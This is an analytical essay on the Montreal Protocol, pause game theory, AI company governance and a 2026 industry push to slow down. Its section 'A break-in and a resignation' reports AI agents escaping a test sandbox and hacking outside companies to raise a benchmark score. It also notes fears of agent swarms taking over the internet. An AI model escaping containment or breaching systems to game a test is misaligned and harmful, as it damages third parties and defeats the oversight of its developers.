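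DuPont didn't get everything it hoped for. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs, and electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water instead of waiting for a new solvent.

### Results

Sunstein reports that global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent by 2007. In 2022, the treaty's scientific panel predicted that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Adapting a Canadian study, Sunstein roughly estimates the treaty's worldwide costs at $235 billion and its benefits at more than $1.1 trillion. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites a calculation that the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the main climate treaty of the time was meant to.

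Many countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than the treaty required, which suggests that they were already willing and would have made some cuts without it. Sunstein points out that they may also have been reacting to the negotiations, so the early cuts don't prove this.

The reluctant members are better evidence that the treaty did more than attract countries already willing to act. European governments had wanted a freeze and accepted a 50 percent cut, and India had meant to build more CFC plants. The rules also became much stricter after countries had joined. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Under the original text, a two-thirds majority representing half of all consumption could tighten existing limits, and the decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it. If only willing countries had joined, the treaty would have lost members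 when the rules tightened.

### The CFC-11 that shouldn't have been there

Barrett (1998) argued that deterring free riders, rather than getting members to comply, is the hard part of international cooperation. Thirty years after the treaty, however, compliance slipped. In May 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once a common foaming agent, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Yet governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

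The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't tell where the rest came from because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

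China had taken the fund's money to close its CFC factories. After emissions rose, its government carried out inspections and shut down some illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise, and most of the drop came from eastern China.

No country imposed trade sanctions on China over the emissions. They fell so soon after the scientists published their findings that exposure probably caused the drop, although the government also had little to lose by stopping the culprits, which were small firms breaking Chinese law. Even so, emissions had been rising for six years before anyone announced it.

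### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries, had none of these advantages. Cutting emissions meant changing the whole energy supply. Influential estimates suggested that the treaty would cost the United States more than it gained, so it never ratified, and nothing in the treaty penalized it for staying out. Developing countries joined but had no limits. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, and in 2005 was about 30 percent over its target. The penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the next period. A country could escape this by insisting on a generous new limit or by leaving, and Canada left. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would have solved these problems as easily as they did for the Montreal Protocol, since nearly every product involves some carbon and the amount is hard to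 calculate. Others put more of the blame on lobbying by fossil-fuel companies, which, unlike DuPont, had no obvious replacement to sell.

### A treaty on AI

Some researchers want governments to agree to stop, at least temporarily, before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all economically valuable work. The usual objection is that the United States and China would never trust each other enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a pause by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that, shortly after a public call for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

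Rivalry alone doesn't rule out a treaty. The Soviet Union ratified the Montreal Protocol in November 1988, during the Cold War. But advanced AI might give one side a substantial military advantage, which CFCs did not.

The obvious first move is to offer to pause if the other side does. Governments have often made this kind of offer on climate. Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) lists offers by Margaret Thatcher, the European Union and Japan to cut emissions if other big economies did the same. The offers achieved little, in his view because nobody could have enforced an agreement. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg also ran a laboratory game in which players pledged contributions and reviewed each other's pledges. The reviews led players to pledge more but barely changed how much they gave.

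The Montreal Protocol combined a trade penalty with a way to detect violations, and a substitute was available. For AI, the closest substitute would be systems that provide most of the profit and military value with much less danger. Specialized tools for designing drugs might satisfy a hospital, but not a military commander who fears a rival's superintelligence. A powerful general system that its developers could reliably control would be a true substitute, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

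Advanced chips look like the best material for a trade penalty, because very few companies can make them. The United States began restricting their sale to China in 2022, but its aim was to slow China down, and the restrictions applied no matter how cautious Chinese developers were. They therefore give China a reason to make its own chips but no reason to accept limits. A ban modelled on the Montreal Protocol would have to end when China joined the agreement. It would also need to threaten the United States, which designs most of the chips, and it is hard to see who could do that. Barrett's tipping point depends on having so many members that outsiders can't afford to lose them as customers, and no such group exists when two countries dominate.

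Monitoring may be the hardest part of the protocol to copy for AI. Scientists caught the CFC-11 producers by sampling the air in other countries, so they didn't need permission from the country where the producers were. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use is hard to hide, but neither reveals whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Checking that would take inspectors or tamper-proof hardware, and the host country would have to agree to it. Violations would also have to be found faster. The six-year delay in finding illegal CFC-11 slowed the ozone layer's recovery a little, but a secret AI project would take much less than six years to finish.

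### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked when a selfish state would choose to pause even so. In their model of May 2026, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

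Here s is the chance that the state keeps control of a superintelligence if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. This chance is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control, which falls on both states. Racing also makes a state faster, so in the paper's main case, a state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

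These are one state's payoffs in that case when the winner takes everything:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does. In between, each state wants to pause only if the other will. At a C of 4, a state should pause if it sees at least a 31 percent chance that its rival will too. At a C of 2, that chance must be at least 79 percent, so good monitoring matters most when governments are only moderately worried.

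Suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause even while the other races, and the laggard does best to race. Only the laggard then needs persuading, much as India did. Sharing the benefits would help, as the ozone fund did. For equal states, giving the loser of a safe race 0.3 instead of nothing lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

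Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will put C far above 10, and on these numbers should want to pause unilaterally. Governments haven't done so, which suggests they don't believe the 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If a leader thinks racing brings the same speed with only a 1 percent risk, C has to exceed about 38 before pausing is worthwhile, even when the rival is sure to pause.

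Pausing also carries no risk in the model, and the game ends when somebody wins, so nobody can build a second, more dangerous system afterwards. The model treats each country as a single person, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the survival of the state.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising and may make a pause feasible. They cite polls, the international AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. The polls do show public concern, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

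## AI companies that bound themselves: charters, trusts and safety pledges

AI companies can restrain themselves without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier AI companies, both tried to bind themselves while they were still small. They gave people with no financial stake power over the business, and they publicly promised to hold back under certain conditions. Such restraints are easy to accept at first, but they require giving up more once the company has large investors and close rivals, which is also when dropping them is most tempting.

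### OpenAI's charter and capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

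Keeping this promise could end a race, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was. It would also have to make these judgments at the point when winning seemed closest. An executive who wanted to keep competing would only have to doubt the rival's values, and people in this industry readily doubt each other's. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety.

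OpenAI, a non-profit, couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it set up a company under its board's control that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

A cap like this can make investors more careful. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 50 times their money, while a reckless one has a 10 percent chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns an average of 100 times the investment, so investors who care only about average returns prefer it. With the cap, that average falls to 10 times, and they prefer the cautious plan. But the cap only affects gambles with enormous prizes, and investors could still get very rich by rushing.

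### Five days in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

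The employees were in an assurance game. An employee who quit alone would lose a lot of money and change nothing, but if nearly everyone left, the directors would have no company to govern. The letter let staff see how many others were willing to go, and Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. The letter was a kind of conditional commitment, and it helped staff defeat the directors, whose job was to put the mission first.

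Money wasn't the employees' only motive, since many admired Altman and the directors had explained very little. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So nobody knows what staff would have done if the directors had shown them evidence of a serious danger. But the legal power to fire a chief executive is much less useful when the staff and the main investor can leave together.

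### What OpenAI kept

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have taken it to court. It completed a different restructuring in October 2025:

| Restraint | Original form | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | The non-profit's board ran the company | The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and owns about 26 percent of it |
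| Capped profits | Returns above the cap went to the non-profit | No cap |
| Promise to help a rival | OpenAI decided when it applied | Still in the charter, with OpenAI still the judge |

The attorneys general also obtained a promise that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a release. But at first almost the same people sat on both boards, so the non-profit's directors were largely supervising themselves.

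OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the company mainly because two outside officials had the legal power to object, and the company's promises alone might not have been enough.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business now is too. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference this can make with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations. But they also have wide freedom to decide what benefits the public, so the legal form protects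 directors who want to be careful more than it protects the public from directors who don't.

Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. In October 2026 the trustees were the global health specialist Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

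Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the company announced in April 2026 that this had happened. But one of the trust's four directors resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules at the time. The seat was still empty in late October, though the trustees could have filled it themselves.

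In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale and a private one alongside it raised about $117 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with regulators before the sale, the company divides power among five kinds of shares:

| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
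| Class T | the trust | elect a majority of directors |
| Class F | the seven founders, jointly | 50.1 percent on other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Class E | other employees | limited matters only |
| Class A | public investors | one per share |
| Class N | mainly business partners | almost none |

Public investors therefore can't force the company to put profit first. The founders and staff have more influence. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. For one of these, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.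 If the employees side with management, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's staff had power in 2023 because they threatened to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal say in part of any similar conflict. This could protect the company from foolish trustees, but many of the staff who vote will own stock and would lose money from a costly delay.

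Suppliers can also pressure Anthropic without a vote. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue. Regardless of who elects its directors, Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to pay for these commitments.

There is no public record of the trust overruling management on safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

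### A promise to pause

Anthropic has already faced that prospect with its best-known pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, and promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

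Anthropic's safety pledge had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

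The company hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting them to save time. A company that announces a safety policy may attract cautious customers and idealistic engineers, and its rivals then have to explain why they have none. This incentive is partly esteem and partly money, and it should work for cheap measures. If a filter costs $10 million a year and wins customers worth $30 million, a selfish rival will copy it. But no rival will copy a pause that costs billions for the sake of its reputation.

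Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version with its own assessment of what had worked. To comply with its third safety level, it had built increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It had activated that level's safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version's announcement, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

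Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the spread of these policies. But the British government had also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May. Rivals also copied the escape clause. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

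Anthropic also policed itself, with mixed results. After the first year it admitted several small lapses, including finishing some tests three days late, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards but also narrowed them, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, but a company that sets its own safety rules can find reasons to loosen them.

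### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. A company that paused alone, it said, would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a collective action problem, as Anthropic said.

Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds hadn't worked as intended. It had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, and hoped that the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because newer models had come out by the time the trials finished. The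 higher safety levels looked unattainable for a single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

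The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain the safeguards it activated in 2025, but protection from theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

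Williams and Freund describe the main change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic sets out these conditional commitments in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

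| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
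| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the pause. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

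The condition about careful competitors is also hard to meet. Suppose five rivals are close to building such a model, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its risks are under control. The chance that all five can is about 33 percent. Even if they all can, Anthropic needs strong evidence of it, which is hard to get because companies keep their most advanced models and much of their security secret.

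If every company promised to match careful competitors, they could keep the promise by all being careful or all being careless. One company would still have to be careful first, and Appendix A has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's entry threshold to protect that company, because Anthropic wrote the appendix alone.

Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply. It doesn't define "soon" or say how large a lead must be to count as significant, and it admits that it will often lack the information it needs and have to rely on its best judgment. The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already make the world dangerous.

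Outsiders have a smaller role. An independent reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. But reviewers can only comment, and the board can change the whole policy after consulting the trust.

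### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, although in a narrow sense it broke nothing, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some people chose where to work or whom to support partly on that understanding. In an earlier discussion, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

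Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version but concedes that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He says he was among those who showed poor judgement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn and said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors raced ahead.

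Mowshowitz's more practical complaint is that other companies and governments now have less reason to believe Anthropic's new promises, which it still calls "commitments". He also thinks the company has made it easier for everyone to argue that cooperation is impossible. But he credits it with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and both he and Habryka accept that it would have been a mistake to keep an unworkable promise just because it was a promise.

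Williams and Freund were also negative about the change at first, then became more positive. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own account would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that it was adding little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the open change, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic is still largely assessing itself.

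Anthropic's critics also argue that if only collective action can make AI safe, as the company says, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied to similar criticism that there was too little political will for strict rules. The critics answer that Anthropic could help create that will by saying more loudly that competition is forcing it to take risks.

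Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe deserves some suspicion, since it is also the most profitable conclusion for the company. But it could be right, because a rival a few months behind could use the pause to take the lead, and the total danger might hardly fall. The claim depends on how close the rivals are, how much more dangerous their systems would be and what the company could do with the extra time. It is weaker for a company with a long lead, as Anthropic accepts in Appendix A.

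### A bad pledge or a lone one?

The design was partly to blame for the failure. Anthropic tied its most expensive promise to thresholds it couldn't measure and to higher safety levels it had mostly left undefined. It judged its own compliance and could rewrite the rules when they became burdensome. Williams and Freund suggest some inexpensive improvements, such as a minimum budget for safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of sufficiently capable models. Anthropic could also have given the trust a veto over changes to the policy.

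But better measurement would have made Anthropic face the hard choice sooner, without making it easier. Keeping the promise could have hurt the company far more than breaking it did. A pause that reduced Anthropic's revenue by only a tenth in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost it $1.7 billion. Anthropic drew harsh criticism for dropping the promise, mostly from people who follow AI safety closely, but nine months later investors bought its shares at a price that made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. California can now fine a large AI company for violating its own published safety framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, and the company can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons.

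A heavier penalty would have made the promise more believable, but it would also have forced Anthropic to stop even when stopping alone might do little good. Mowshowitz makes the better suggestion that a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so prominently from the start. An offer in 2023 to pause if named competitors did too would have given them a reason to respond. Instead, Anthropic gave many people the impression that it would stop alone, and left the condition about competitors in a footnote.

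The safeguards of 2025 are the best evidence that a lone pledge can achieve something. Anthropic says its policy made it build them, and a public deadline may well have helped its safety staff get resources from busy colleagues. But there is no identical company without a pledge to compare it with. Anthropic's founders wrote the policy because they already worried about these risks, and those worries could account for much of what the company did afterwards. The pledge plausibly got a willing company to take manageable steps sooner. It was never likely to make even a willing company give up its place in the race. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic was telling investors that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

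## The 2026 attempt by rival AI companies to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people at Anthropic's rivals said they wanted to slow down too. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

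The signatories said that competition made it too hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They didn't promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit in their 2023 letter, but this statement contained no threat, and signing it took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

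Even a statement that is easy to make can help in an assurance game, where people hold back because they don't know what the others will do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

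Their bosses were moving in the same direction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals with similar diagnoses and remedies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

### A break-in and a resignation

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They had then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training its own models because of it. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents.

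OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

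*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that members of Congress, with elections less than two months away, saw a chance to win votes by cracking down on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The threat of such laws gave a company that cared only about profit a reason to propose a milder slowdown of its own.

### What Amodei proposed

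On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the whole industry should slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

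Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he wasn't asking them to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls to slow down had made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

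His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Agree on what they can, and find ways to verify it |

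Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on. He expected shared testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still. He accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

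The replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Musk and Hassabis committed to nothing in their replies, but Altman made a promise specific enough for outsiders to check later whether he had kept it. His promise looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei had long hoped for. Amodei's follow-up essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes one way he has tried to start such races. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those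 companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This method can help spread the use of evaluators, who cost a company little.

### Slowing down without forming a cartel

When competitors agree to slow down, they also agree to hold back products, which antitrust law exists to prevent. If three companies that would each have launched a better and cheaper model in March agree to wait until June, their customers pay more for three months, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer.

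The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead anticipated this problem in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He argued that companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust law might deter them even when cooperation was clearly beneficial. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might not allow it.

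On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement existed, and executives who publicly favour the same idea haven't necessarily made one.

If the companies had made an agreement, they would have had difficulty defending it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful, and left it to Congress to make exceptions on that basis.

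Companies can, however, legally join in asking the government for a law that restricts them all, and each can slow down on its own. A conditional commitment would best solve an assurance game, but it carries legal risk. A chief executive who publicly offers to delay a model if two named rivals delay theirs may seem to be inviting them to collude.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks on safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption before working on safety. They were partly talking about different things, since a company can hire evaluators without anyone's permission but needs some legal protection to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would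 welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for joint testing, but it seems like weak protection for an agreement to delay products worth billions of dollars, especially against private plaintiffs, whom it doesn't bind.

### Whose interest does it serve?

Some critics thought the idea served the companies that proposed it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell generic versions. It argued that Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that failed independent safety tests would hurt developers who give their models away. Trent likewise wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

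The charge is plausible for tests and audits, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $20 million audit would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a startup may have to close. The charge is less plausible for the slowdown itself, because a leader that slows down gives the companies behind it time to catch up, unless the rule slows them too.

The proposal could still be good even if the companies were acting out of self-interest. DuPont expected to make money from a ban on CFCs, and the ban still protected the ozone layer. But self-interest would give outsiders a reason to look closely at who writes the rules and whom those rules restrict.

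David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked for President Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick for the election season. This test isn't quite fair, because in an assurance game a sincere company also refuses to go first. But a company that wants to be believed can make some sacrifice alone, and if none ever did, Sacks's explanation would be more plausible.

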